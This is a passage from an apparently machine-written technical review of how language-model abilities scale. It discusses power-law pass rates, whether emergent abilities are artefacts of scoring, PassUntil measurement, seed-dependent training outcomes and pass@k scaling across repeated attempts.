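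Changing the cutoff alone can reverse the order in which two tasks pass. Suppose task A has C = 0.5 and α = 0.25, and task B has C = 2 and α = 0.5. With a margin of 0.2 on both, A passes at a scale of 39 and B at 100. With a margin of 0.05, A passes at 10,000 and B at 1,600. The crossing scale is very sensitive to the margin when α is small, because halving the margin multiplies the scale by 2^(1/α). At the Pythia exponent of 0.083, that factor is about 4,200.

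Wang also reanalysed four published training trajectories, covering 29 tasks, to see whether models learn component skills and the tasks built from them in a consistent order. Wang tested whether models agree more on the order of a composite task and its own components than on the order of that task and unrelated simple ones. Agreement was 0.029 higher for the true components when Wang summarised each trajectory by the area under its curve, but 0.068 lower when Wang used the steepest step. Both uncertainty ranges included zero, so the data do not settle the question.

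A benchmark score adds up many such crossings. Assume that all tasks share the same loss curve but have different margins. At scale s, a task remains unsolved if its margin is smaller than C·s^(−α). If the density of margins m behaves as m^(β−1) near zero, the share of tasks with margins below a small value m is proportional to m^β. Substituting C·s^(−α) for m gives

unsolved share ∝ s^(−αβ).

α describes how fast the model learns, and β describes which tasks the benchmark's designers chose. The table shows a worked example with α = 0.3, C = 1 and margins between 0 and 1.

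| Scale s | Many tasks near the floor (β = 0.5) | Margins evenly spread (β = 1) | Few tasks near the floor (β = 2) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 100 | 50% | 25% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 13% | 1.6% |
| Slope | −0.15 | −0.30 | −0.60 |

The loss curve is identical in all three columns, so the fourfold difference in slope comes only from the choice of tasks. The unsolved share plots as a straight line, while the pass rate, which is one minus that share, bends as it approaches 100%.

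In this example the loss above its floor is also a power law, so the choice of tasks changes an exponent that already exists. The choice of tasks can also create a power law when the score doesn't follow one. If the score is again a·ln(s), but without noise, and the cutoffs follow an exponential distribution with mean b, the unsolved share is exactly s^(−a/b). With a = 1 and b = 2, it falls from 100% at s = 1 to 32% at s = 10 and 10% at s = 100. The score grows logarithmically, and the power law comes entirely from the distribution of task difficulty. A single benchmark average can't distinguish this case from noise in the attempts, because at a given score, passing depends only on the difference between the noise and the cutoff. Repeated attempts at each task would distinguish them, since without noise a model always passes a task or always fails it.

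The power law also needs tasks with arbitrarily small margins. If the smallest margin is above zero, every task is solved by some finite scale, and the power law ends there. Faulty tasks that no model can pass flatten the line. If 5% of tasks in the evenly spread column were faulty, the unsolved share would be 17% at s = 1,000 and 11% at s = 10,000, and the slope between those points would be −0.19 instead of −0.30.

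Averaging many tasks does not always produce a power law. *EdgeBench* (2026) tracks how agents improve with time spent in an environment, and derives conditions under which many jagged task curves average to a smooth S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time. The main condition is that the tasks have similar midpoints and similar speeds of learning. A power law over several orders of magnitude requires crossing points that also span several orders of magnitude. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) applies the same argument about densities near zero to repeated sampling, using each problem's chance of success.

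### Discrete skills that add up to a smooth curve

Conversely, abrupt changes in individual skills can add up to a smooth change in overall loss. In their quantization model, Michaud and colleagues suppose that a language model learns separate skills, called quanta, each of which is either learned or not. The language model learns the most frequently used skills first. Text requires the k-th skill with a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)), and each skill reduces the loss by the same amount wherever it applies.

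After the model has learned n skills, the loss above the floor is proportional to the total frequency of the skills it still lacks. Adding up k^(−(α+1)) for all k above n gives approximately n^(−α)/α. The loss therefore falls smoothly as n^(−α), even though the model learns each skill in one step.

The exponent depends on what the horizontal axis measures. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size and the exponent is α. If learning a skill takes a fixed number of examples of it, rare skills need much more data overall, so n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), where D is the total number of examples. The exponent is then α/(α+1). With α = 0.4, the log-log slope is −0.40 against parameters and −0.29 against data.

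Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies follow a power law. In each subtask, a small neural network must determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits, out of 100, is odd or even. The networks learned individual subtasks suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the average loss followed a smooth power law. The mechanism can therefore work when the data have this structure.

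The evidence from real language models is weaker. On Pythia models, the loss on some words dropped at one model size, but more typically it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues also grouped 10,000 word predictions by the similarity of their gradients, which indicate the parts of the network that each prediction uses. If the groups correspond to skills, the measured loss exponent implies that their sizes should fall with rank with a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This agrees with their model but is not a severe test of it. Michaud and colleagues call the assumption that everything a model learns is discrete probably their riskiest, and concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

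More recent work supports the idea of steps beneath a smooth average. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) trains models on synthetic problems of varying difficulty and finds that easier levels improve before harder ones. A sum of S-shaped curves closely reproduces the average loss, both when all difficulty levels are equally common and when their frequencies follow a power law. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) proposes an explanation for the frequencies based on percolation, the theory of how randomly linked points form clusters. When a giant cluster is about to form, cluster sizes follow a power law, and each cluster acts as one skill.

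The exponent nevertheless depends on more than the frequencies. Zhao and Ren separate how often a feature occurs from its importance, meaning how much it reduces the loss. If occurrence falls with rank as r^(−z) and importance as r^(−w), the exponent for data is (w − 1)/z. Setting both z and w to 1.4 gives 0.29, the same as in the quantization model. Zhao and Ren also show that the power law must end if the list of features is finite. With 500 skills and α = 0.4, the local slope against the number learned would already be −0.51 after 10 skills and −0.84 after 100.

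The exponent also depends on the order of learning. In the quantization model, all skills make progress at once and the rare ones take longer. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares this with a "domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another at a steady pace. With the same skill frequencies, the domino model gives the same exponent for training steps as for parameters. According to the paper, this is closer to published scaling laws, because the quantization model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. Wang proves a more general result for learners that skip valuable components. For example, if the value of components falls as rank^(−1.6) and the number learned before the first gap, counting from the most valuable, grows as budget^0.25, the exponent can lie anywhere between 0.15 and 0.40, compared with 0.60 for learning in perfect order.

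In practice, parameters and data both limit learning. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the quantization model to this case. Repeated passes over the same text add no new rare skills, so a larger model gains less when unique text is scarce.

### How the conditions differ from those in physics

The false exponent that Font-Clos and colleagues found depends on multiplicative noise, but a pass rate can follow a spurious power law without it. In the first worked example, the noise is exponential and additive, and the power law comes from the shape of the noise's tail. Chains of steps and mixtures of cutoffs can produce a power law without any noise in the underlying score.

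In the birth-death process, the false exponent is also the same, 3/2, at every high cutoff, but pass rates have no such fixed value. Their slopes depend on how consistent the attempts are and which tasks the benchmark contains. The same models can therefore have different exponents on two benchmarks, and an analyst can't recognise the artefact from the value of the slope.

With enough data, the true exponent of the birth-death process becomes visible. But a pass rate that follows a power law because of exponential noise reaches 100% at a scale of e^(τ/a), and no truer exponent appears at larger scales. In the worked example, raising the cutoff from 6 to 8 increases that scale from 403 to 2,981.

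| Source of the curve | What follows a power law | When it looks like a jump | What sets the slope |
|:---|:---|:---|:---|
| One cutoff, exponential noise | The pass rate, until it reaches 100% | When the noise is small compared with the progress | Progress divided by noise, a/b |
| One cutoff, Gaussian noise | Nothing exactly | When the noise is small compared with the progress | Progress, noise, the cutoff and the range of scales |
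| A chain of steps | The negative logarithm of the pass rate | When the loss per step falls steeply | The exponent of the loss per step, α |
| Many cutoffs, power-law loss | The share of unsolved tasks | When the crossing scales lie close together | Learning and task choice, αβ |
| Many cutoffs, logarithmic score | The share of unsolved tasks, if cutoffs thin out exponentially | When the cutoffs lie close together | Progress divided by the spread of cutoffs, a/b |
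| Discrete skills | The total loss above its floor | For single skills, but not for the total | Skill frequencies, order of learning and the horizontal axis |

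## Do sudden jumps in ability disappear under continuous scoring?

Some published jumps disappear when researchers re-score the same answers with partial credit, and others remain. The dispute began when *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that scoring rules create many of the emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues had described.

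Schaeffer and colleagues treat emergent abilities as both sharp and unpredictable, but a performance curve can have either property without the other. It can rise steeply at a predictable model size, or begin to rise gradually at an unexpected one.

### Arithmetic with partial credit

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying pairs of two-digit numbers and adding pairs of four-digit numbers. Each prompt included two worked examples. Under exact match, performance jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. Schaeffer and colleagues then re-scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) you would have to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer. On this measure, performance improved smoothly with model size.

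Schaeffer and colleagues argue that exact match multiplies the chances of getting each token right, whereas edit distance roughly adds up the errors. Small tests can also miss low ability. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions. When they generated more questions, every model scored above chance on both tasks. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the answers grew longer, as expected if the chances multiply.

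The same reasoning applies to an older jump in three-digit addition, which Berti and colleagues cite as a striking example of abrupt improvement. Three models of increasing size scored 1%, 8% and 80%. The last column of the table shows the per-digit accuracy that would produce these scores if every answer had three digits and the errors were independent.

| Parameters | Exact match | Implied accuracy per digit |
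|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The last two models differ in size by a factor of 13 and the first two by a factor of only about 2, so their gains are easier to compare per tenfold increase in parameters. On that basis, exact match rose by 21 percentage points between the first two models and by 64 between the last two, while the implied accuracy per digit rose by 64 points and then by 44. Single digits were therefore improving more slowly just as whole answers appeared to take off, so the jump in exact match doesn't require a sudden change in how well the models add. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that errors are not independent, and three results can't confirm the formula.

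Berti and colleagues doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic. If the right answer is 9724, a model that writes 2724 is only one edit away, though it is wrong by 7,000. Edit distance also has small cutoffs, because each token is still either right or wrong. If a model always writes its most likely token, raising the probability of the correct digit from 0.1 to 0.4 may earn no credit. Schaeffer and colleagues ran the models both this way and with random sampling, where the average score does reflect the probabilities. Four models are also very few for judging whether a curve is smooth.

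Berti and colleagues also object that the results from the larger test are plotted on a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from below 10% to almost 100% look gentle. They are right that the rise is still sharp. But the extra questions weaken the claim that it is unpredictable, because they reveal progress in models that had seemed to have no ability.

### Which metrics show jumps

If jumps came from the models, they should appear under every reasonable metric for a task. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, and found possible jumps under at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics. In a list of emergent abilities that one of the original researchers annotated by hand, more than 92% appeared under one of two metrics, exact match or the usual pass/fail rule for multiple-choice questions.

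These counts support the claim that scoring matters, but they don't show how many abilities would still look emergent under a better score. The 92% would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two metrics. The other 8% are the abilities that appeared under other metrics, which may also have cutoffs, but *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* treats them as abilities that remain emergent.

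The count of 5 in 39 also depends on an "emergence score", which divides the range of a model family's results by the median step from one model to the next. Berti and colleagues report that Schaeffer and colleagues required a score above 100, and suggest that a threshold between 20 and 100 would also be reasonable. As an example of a jump that the threshold of 100 misses, they give four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. These results have an emergence score of 8.5, which is too low even for the threshold they suggest. Five models scoring 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.4% and 60% have an emergence score of 599. A high emergence score mostly requires a long flat start, which strict metrics readily produce.

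Some jumps remain even when the scoring gives partial credit. Berti and colleagues list modular arithmetic, naming chemical elements, transliteration and translation from French to English. The translation result is weaker than it looks because it uses BLEU, a score that gives partial credit but still has a cutoff. BLEU is based on matching sequences of one to four words, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a perfect three-word translation scores zero because it contains no four-word sequence.

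Schaeffer and colleagues also warn about chance findings. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes roughly 88,000 combinations. Some of these would probably show a jump by luck.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether a metric alone can produce a jump by creating jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. In one experiment, small networks learned to compress and rebuild photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as network size increased. For some error cutoffs, however, the number of images below the cutoff rose abruptly at a certain network size. One such cutoff was 0.003. In another experiment, networks classified handwritten characters and got credit only if they classified every character in a sequence correctly. Accuracy on single characters rose steadily with network size, but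 the all-or-nothing score jumped.

The image experiments show that a cutoff can create a jump, because the underlying scores are known and smooth, but they don't show how often this happens in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some reported emergent abilities appear to be artefacts, and state explicitly that they are not claiming language models lack emergent abilities.

### Pass rates too low for ordinary tests

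In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu and colleagues kept the strict pass mark and made the test more sensitive. Their method, PassUntil, generates answers to a question until one or two pass. If the first pass comes at attempt K, the estimated pass rate is 1/K. They usually stopped at 100,000 attempts, so they could measure pass rates as low as about one in 100,000.

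Suppose five models, each ten times larger than the last, have pass rates of 0.001%, 0.1%, 1.6%, 8.3% and 22%. A test with 100 questions would probably record zero for the first two, so the ability would seem to begin with the third. PassUntil could measure the first two pass rates, whose negative logarithms are 11.5 and 6.9, a ratio of 0.6. If the loss per token follows a power law, each further step multiplies the negative logarithm by 0.6, which gives the other three pass rates. A researcher could therefore have predicted the apparent jump using only the first two models.

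Hu and colleagues tried such a prediction on real models. They fitted curves to the results of models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, then predicted the pass rates of a model with 2.4 billion on HumanEval, which tests programming, and on two tasks that involve working out dates and guessing films from emojis. They fitted either one curve to the average of all questions or a separate curve to each question.

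| Task | Measured pass rate | Predicted from the average | Predicted question by question |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| HumanEval, models trained on code | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, models trained on code and text | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The best prediction was off by 0.05% of the measured value, and the worst by 21%. Emoji Movie is a well-known example of an emergent ability, and here its pass rate was already improving steadily while far below 1%. But the 2.4-billion-parameter model is only 1.6 times larger than the biggest model in the fit, so these predictions were short extrapolations.

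PassUntil also overestimates low pass rates on average if it stops at the first success. If the true rate is 0.1%, the estimate 1/K averages about 0.7%. Waiting for a second success reduces the error to a factor of about two. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove this bias. It is largest for the weakest models, so it makes their curve look flatter than it is.

Better measurement did not make every task predictable. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which models had to pick up unusual patterns from examples in the prompt, with 20 questions per task. On three tasks, the smallest models never passed in 100,000 attempts, which left gaps in the curves. On the other five, progress sped up with model size more than the formula allows, which they call accelerated emergence. A chain of steps would bend the curve the other way, so they suggest that larger models switch to better methods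 for the same task. That explanation fits the data, but they did not look inside the models to check it.

PassUntil does not work on multiple-choice questions. With four options, a model that guesses passes a quarter of the time, which hides any small improvement. Much of the evidence for real thresholds comes from multiple-choice tests.

### Continuous scores that stay at chance

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted performance against pretraining loss, the average error in predicting text during training. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to three trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested them at regular intervals on 12 benchmarks.

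On eight benchmarks, performance improved from the start. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose gradually. Two of the four, MMLU and C-Eval, consist of multiple-choice exam questions, and the other two are English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K word problems. Models of different sizes performed alike at the same loss, which suggests that the threshold depends on how much a model has learned and not directly on its size.

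Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy with two continuous scores on MMLU and C-Eval. One of them, the probability the model gave to the correct option, also stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. It fell before the threshold, but that doesn't necessarily show hidden progress, because the score can improve even if a model learns nothing about the questions. With four options, a model that ignores the question averages 1.5 if it always puts all its probability on the first option, and 0.75 if it always spreads it evenly. Before the threshold, the models did no better than 0.75.

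One of the main results supporting the view that sudden jumps are a mirage comes from Schaeffer and colleagues, who re-scored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score on four BIG-Bench tasks and reported that the jumps disappeared. Du and colleagues compared those Brier scores with guessing and found that only the largest model did better than chance, assuming that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided each score by the number of options. On this reading, the smooth curve mostly shows models becoming less overconfident, and the ability still appears only at the largest size.

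An overconfident model can have some ability and still get a Brier score worse than chance. Suppose a model answers 60% of two-option questions correctly but always gives its choice a probability of 0.9. Its score, divided by the number of options, is 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by giving each option a probability of 0.5. Treating every score worse than the guessing score as zero skill is therefore another kind of cutoff, and it would miss this model's modest skill.

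The probability of the correct option does not have this problem. The correct answers on MMLU and C-Eval are spread evenly over the four options, so any model that ignores the question gives the correct option an average probability of 25%, however confident it is. MMLU has 14,042 questions, which puts the sampling error in accuracy at chance at about 0.4 percentage points, so a small test does not explain the flat stretch either. This is the best evidence from Du and colleagues that a threshold can remain under continuous scoring.

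Their result concerns predictability more than sharpness. Performance rises gradually once the loss falls below 2.2, but results at higher losses give no reason to expect the rise. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes the work as shifting the debate from whether a metric is continuous to how its values compare with a suitable baseline.

The models may also have known more than their answers showed. To do well on MMLU, a model must know the answer and give it in the required format. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* attributes the jumps on MMLU to learning the format. If so, knowledge could grow steadily while the score stays flat. But Du and colleagues observed steady improvement from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format. They suspect that MMLU stays flat for longer because its questions are harder. The format is therefore unlikely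 to be the whole explanation, though their experiment does not separate the effect of format from that of knowledge.

Continuous scores can also improve because a model has learned what an answer should look like, long before it can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Du and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which the probability of the correct answers rose smoothly on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. The probability of the wrong answers rose too, and the two separated only near the end of training.

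### Training runs that split into two groups

A scaling curve usually has one training run at each model size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* studied many runs at each size. In its main experiment, small models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. The 200 runs at each size differed only in their random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of the training data. At several sizes, most runs either largely succeeded or largely failed, with few in between.

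A curve with one run per size can then jump only because one run was in the failing group and the next was in the successful group. With other seeds, the same sizes can produce an almost straight line. Across all 200 runs, the most common result jumped at a certain size, but the average and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. A run counted as successful if it reached at least 20% accuracy. This is itself a cutoff, but the average does not depend on it.

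To check whether exact match had created the two groups, the researchers took the highest token loss in each answer and averaged it over all answers. The two groups remained. This score changes continuously with the token losses, so it has no pass mark. But it is almost as strict as exact match, because a single bad digit determines the score for the whole answer. The researchers chose it because errors were rare and an average over all digits would have hidden them. The result shows that the two groups don't depend on a pass mark, but not that the failed runs lacked every part of the skill.

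The number of groups that appear can also depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose an underlying score is normally distributed across runs, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and a logistic curve converts it into a probability of success. The scores have one peak, but the probabilities have two, near 2% and 98%, even though no cutoff was applied. Two peaks in a continuous score therefore don't prove that there are two kinds of model.

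Other results in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* make it more likely that the groups are real. In one experiment, small models were trained to turn English statements into questions. The training examples were consistent with two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb or moving the main one, but the rules gave different answers on the test sentences. Models with three layers averaged about 70%. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%, so each run had settled on one rule or the other. Changing the metric would not make this difference gradual, because the models' behavior itself differs discretely.

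The evidence from larger language models is less direct. Training one from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so the researchers reset the last part of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model, and retrained it with 80 seeds. When 10% of the training data came from MMLU, one group of runs scored near zero because they did not give valid answers, and the other scored 25% or more. The distribution of MMLU loss across runs also had more than one peak (p < 0.001), while that of the ordinary training loss had only one. This test did not use the highest token loss, so the strictness of that measure cannot explain the peaks in MMLU loss. But much of the difference between the groups was whether a model had learned to answer in the right format.

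Successful runs on the addition task did first appear abruptly, once the models had three layers. When the researchers varied width instead, the threshold was two attention heads (the parts that relate tokens to each other) per layer. In a counting task, no single-layer model could handle sequences longer than those in training, however wide it was. So some minimum size does seem necessary, but it can be well below the size at which a typical run succeeds.

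Averaging over many models can hide sudden jumps as well as reveal gradual changes. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang of 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the 12 benchmarks showed a sharp jump, even with ordinary scoring. This is good evidence that sharp jumps are not typical of published models as a whole. But the models came from many families, and if each family jumped at a different size, the combined curve would still look smooth.

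### Sudden changes during training

Some researchers look for sudden changes within a single training run instead of comparing models of different sizes. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They repeated the training with five seeds and analysed the text generated during training. The loss fell smoothly, but several other statistics changed together around epochs 230 to 250 (an epoch is nominally one pass through the training data). The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the number of different misspelt words peaked and then collapsed.

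Hong and Hong present this as an answer to Schaeffer and colleagues because their own statistics are continuous. But they all start from a pass/fail decision. A word counts as correct only if it occurs in the training text, so one wrong letter makes the whole word fail. By default, the model also wrote the most likely character each time, which adds another cutoff.

Hong and Hong's main statistic illustrates the problem. They divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. For independent rare events, this ratio is close to 1. During training, the ratio fell from about 1 to below 1 for correct words and rose from below 1 to about 1 for incorrect words. They interpret this exchange as a sign that the model had reorganised itself.

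A gradual increase in correct words would produce the same exchange. If each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the number of correct words in a window follows a binomial distribution. The ratio of variance to mean is then 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect words. As q rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the first ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Hong and Hong also measured how far the counts were from a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events, but this measurement is not independent confirmation because it uses the same counts.

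The binomial formula does not explain all the findings. During the transition, the ratio for correct words briefly returned towards 1, and the model temporarily produced more kinds of misspelling. These changes could reflect a real change in how the model builds words, but the evidence comes from one small model and one text. A continuous measure, such as the probability of each correct word, would be a better test.

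*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti et al., 2025) describes POLCA, a method that splits the change in loss on each token into contributions from different directions in the model's parameters. It then groups tokens whose contributions change in similar ways. Some groups had a smooth total loss but a sudden drop along one direction, including one that involved predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. When the researchers grouped tokens by total loss instead, they found no sudden changes except very early in training.

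This analysis needs no pass mark, so a scoring cutoff can't explain the drops. But it involves choosing directions and groups, and searching through many of them will turn up some abrupt curves. A drop along one direction can also offset a rise along another, so it doesn't necessarily make the model suddenly better at anything. The result is still a useful warning against assuming that all the learning beneath a smooth loss curve was smooth.

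A 2025 study by Gu and colleagues, described by Berti and colleagues, gives stronger evidence for a real threshold. They trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. Below a certain share of biographies, the models memorised almost nothing from them, even when each fact appeared thousands of times. Model size had a similar threshold. Both thresholds also appeared in the loss on held-out text, a measure with no pass mark or guessing floor. Gu and colleagues explain that models have limited capacity, which training devotes to whatever reduces the total loss most, so the biographies get almost none until they are common enough or the model is large enough.

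A curve alone may not be enough to confirm or rule out emergence. Berti and colleagues favour Krakauer and colleagues' proposal to call an ability emergent only if researchers can identify a new internal mechanism that explains it. Zhao considers a claim of emergence stronger if it holds up under different metrics, prompts and subsets of the data, and has evidence of a mechanism behind it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that methods for explaining those workings have lagged behind what models can do. Most claims of emergence remain undecided if a known mechanism is required. Berti and colleagues note that researchers have not yet looked for such mechanisms behind most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed.

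### Cutoffs that matter in practice

Partial credit seems irrelevant for some tasks. A proof with a false step is invalid, and an encryption key with one wrong bit does not open the file. Hu and colleagues reject smoother metrics partly for this reason. They argue that if people care about exact match, showing that some other score improves smoothly does not explain why exact match rises suddenly.

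Schaeffer and colleagues advise anyone who prefers a strict metric to collect enough data to measure low pass rates. They do not say that strict metrics are wrong, and they accept that the best metric may depend on what people value. They know of no study of whether human judgements have thresholds.

The objection is right about usefulness, but a sudden gain in usefulness can come from gradual improvement in the system. Imagine a system that guesses the 128-bit key to an encrypted file and gets each bit right with the same probability, independently. At 95% per bit, it recovers the whole key in 0.14% of attempts. At 99%, it succeeds in 28%, and at 99.9% in 88%. The file's owner would experience a sudden loss of security, although the system's accuracy per bit rose by less than five percentage points.

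Near misses may also be useful, even though strict scoring counts them as failures. At 95% accuracy per bit, a typical guess at the 128-bit key has about six wrong bits. There are 5.4 billion ways to choose which six to change, and a computer could try them all, so an attacker could open the file long before the system regularly guessed the whole key. A proof with one false step can also be useful if that step is easy to repair. The value of an almost-right answer depends on how easily someone can find and correct its errors.

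A continuous score helps with forecasting only if it is related to the result that matters. Berti and colleagues mention two models that predicted text equally well but differed greatly on downstream tasks. A forecaster worried about a dangerous ability would do better to measure its very low pass rates directly, as PassUntil does, than to rely on a smooth score for something else. But if the true pass rate is zero until some threshold, as a real jump would imply, even 100,000 attempts below that threshold would give no warning.

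## Why does success over repeated attempts follow a power law?

Hu and colleagues gave models up to 100,000 attempts at a question to measure very low pass rates. Other researchers treat the number of attempts as a kind of scale and plot pass@k against it. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over all tasks in a benchmark.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, sampled up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On 128 problems from MATH, the smallest models gained enormously. Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters, had a pass@1 of 0.27% and a pass@10,000 of 57%. For most models and benchmarks, the negative logarithm of pass@k fell roughly as a power law:

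−ln(pass@k) ≈ a·k^(−b).

When pass@k is close to 100%, its negative logarithm nearly equals the failure rate, the share of tasks still unsolved. Under the formula, the failure rate then falls as k^(−b).

The power law is puzzling because the failure rate on any single task falls exponentially. If a model passes each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, it fails all k of them with probability (1 − p)^k, so each further attempt multiplies the failure rate by the same factor. With p = 1%, the failure rate is 37% after 100 attempts, 0.7% after 500 and 0.004% after 1,000. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* found this exponential decline on each of the 128 problems.

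Dependence between attempts could slow the decline, but there is little sign of it. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed five sessions in which a small Llama model made 256 attempts at each of 500 MATH problems. The model's success rate on a given problem hardly varied between sessions. This variation produced a correlation of 0.0007 between attempts, compared with 0.40 from differences in difficulty between problems. The power law must therefore come from the mixture of tasks.

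### A mixture of easy and hard tasks

Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks have a success rate of 0.1 per attempt, a quarter have 0.01, an eighth have 0.001, and so on. The table shows the failure rate in the first four of these groups and in the whole benchmark.

| Attempts k | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 | Whole benchmark |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 34.9% | 90.4% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 64.9% |
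| 100 | 0.003% | 36.6% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 32.9% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.004% | 36.8% | 90.5% | 16.5% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 0.005% | 36.8% | 8.2% |

Each group's failure rate falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average failure rate halves with each tenfold increase in attempts, which is a power law with exponent 0.30. After k attempts, the model has solved nearly all tasks with p well above 1/k and few with p well below it, so the average failure rate is roughly the share of tasks with p below 1/k. With ten times as many attempts, the model solves one more group, and the remaining groups contain half as many tasks in total.

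### The condition for a power law

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* proves when this happens. Let the density of success rates near zero behave as C·p^(b−1), which means that the share of tasks with p below a small value x is proportional to x^b. Then for large k,

failure rate ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, here just a constant.

When k is large, tasks with p much larger than 1/k add almost nothing to the failure rate. For the other tasks, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), so the failure rate is approximately the integral of C·p^(b−1)·e^(−kp) over p. Substituting u = kp turns this into C·k^(−b) times the integral of u^(b−1)·e^(−u), which equals Γ(b) and does not depend on k.

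Conversely, if the failure rate falls as k^(−b), the density must behave as p^(b−1) near zero. The failure rate at k depends mainly on the density around p = 1/k, so a power law at every large k fixes the density at every small p. The proof assumes that the density is well behaved near zero and that no task has a success rate of exactly zero. The benchmark in the table violates the first assumption because its success rates take only discrete values, and its curve deviates from a straight line by about 4% between the rows.

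Many familiar distributions meet the condition. Any continuous density with a positive value at zero gives b = 1. Beta distributions, a family of curves between 0 and 1, give b equal to their first parameter. If every task has the same success rate, or if no task is harder than some limit, the failure rate eventually falls exponentially. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) adds that if the density shrinks as fast as exp(−c/p^α) near zero, for positive c and α, the failure rate falls faster than any power law.

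In *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, Levi (2024) had already derived a power law from an assumption about memorisation and confirmed its predictions on a simple generative model. The later theorems are more general because they assume nothing about how the model solves a task.

### Seven models on the same problems

The table gives the exponents that *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* fitted to Pythia models on the 128 MATH problems. The last two columns are calculated from these fits. One is 2^(1/b), the factor by which attempts must increase to halve −ln(pass@k).

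| Parameters | Exponent b | Increase in attempts to halve −ln(pass@k) | Fitted pass@10,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 70 million | 0.194 | 36 times | 26% |
| 160 million | 0.280 | 12 times | 61% |
| 410 million | 0.286 | 11 times | 67% |
| 1 billion | 0.315 | 9 times | 74% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.336 | 8 times | 83% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.348 | 7 times | 84% |
| 12 billion | 0.370 | 7 times | 87% |

A small exponent b means difficulty varies widely. *DecompRL* (2026) shows that the fitted formula is equivalent to a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, for the logarithm of the number of attempts a task needs. The curve's width is proportional to 1/b. For Pythia-160M, one standard deviation is a factor of about 100 in the number of attempts.

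These fits are less exact than the straight lines make them look. For Pythia-160M, the fitted formula gives 0.14% at one attempt, half the measured rate, and 61% at 10,000 attempts, where the measured rate was 57%. Although k increases 10,000-fold, −ln(pass@k) falls only about tenfold, from 5.9 to 0.56. The theorem describes the limit in which almost every task is solved, but here 43% were still unsolved after 10,000 attempts. The exponents in the table are therefore apparent exponents, and the data don't show that they match the asymptotic ones. Brown and colleagues call their fits less exact than training scaling laws, and cite Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F-MATH, a set of formal proofs, as a clear exception.

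### A power law that ends

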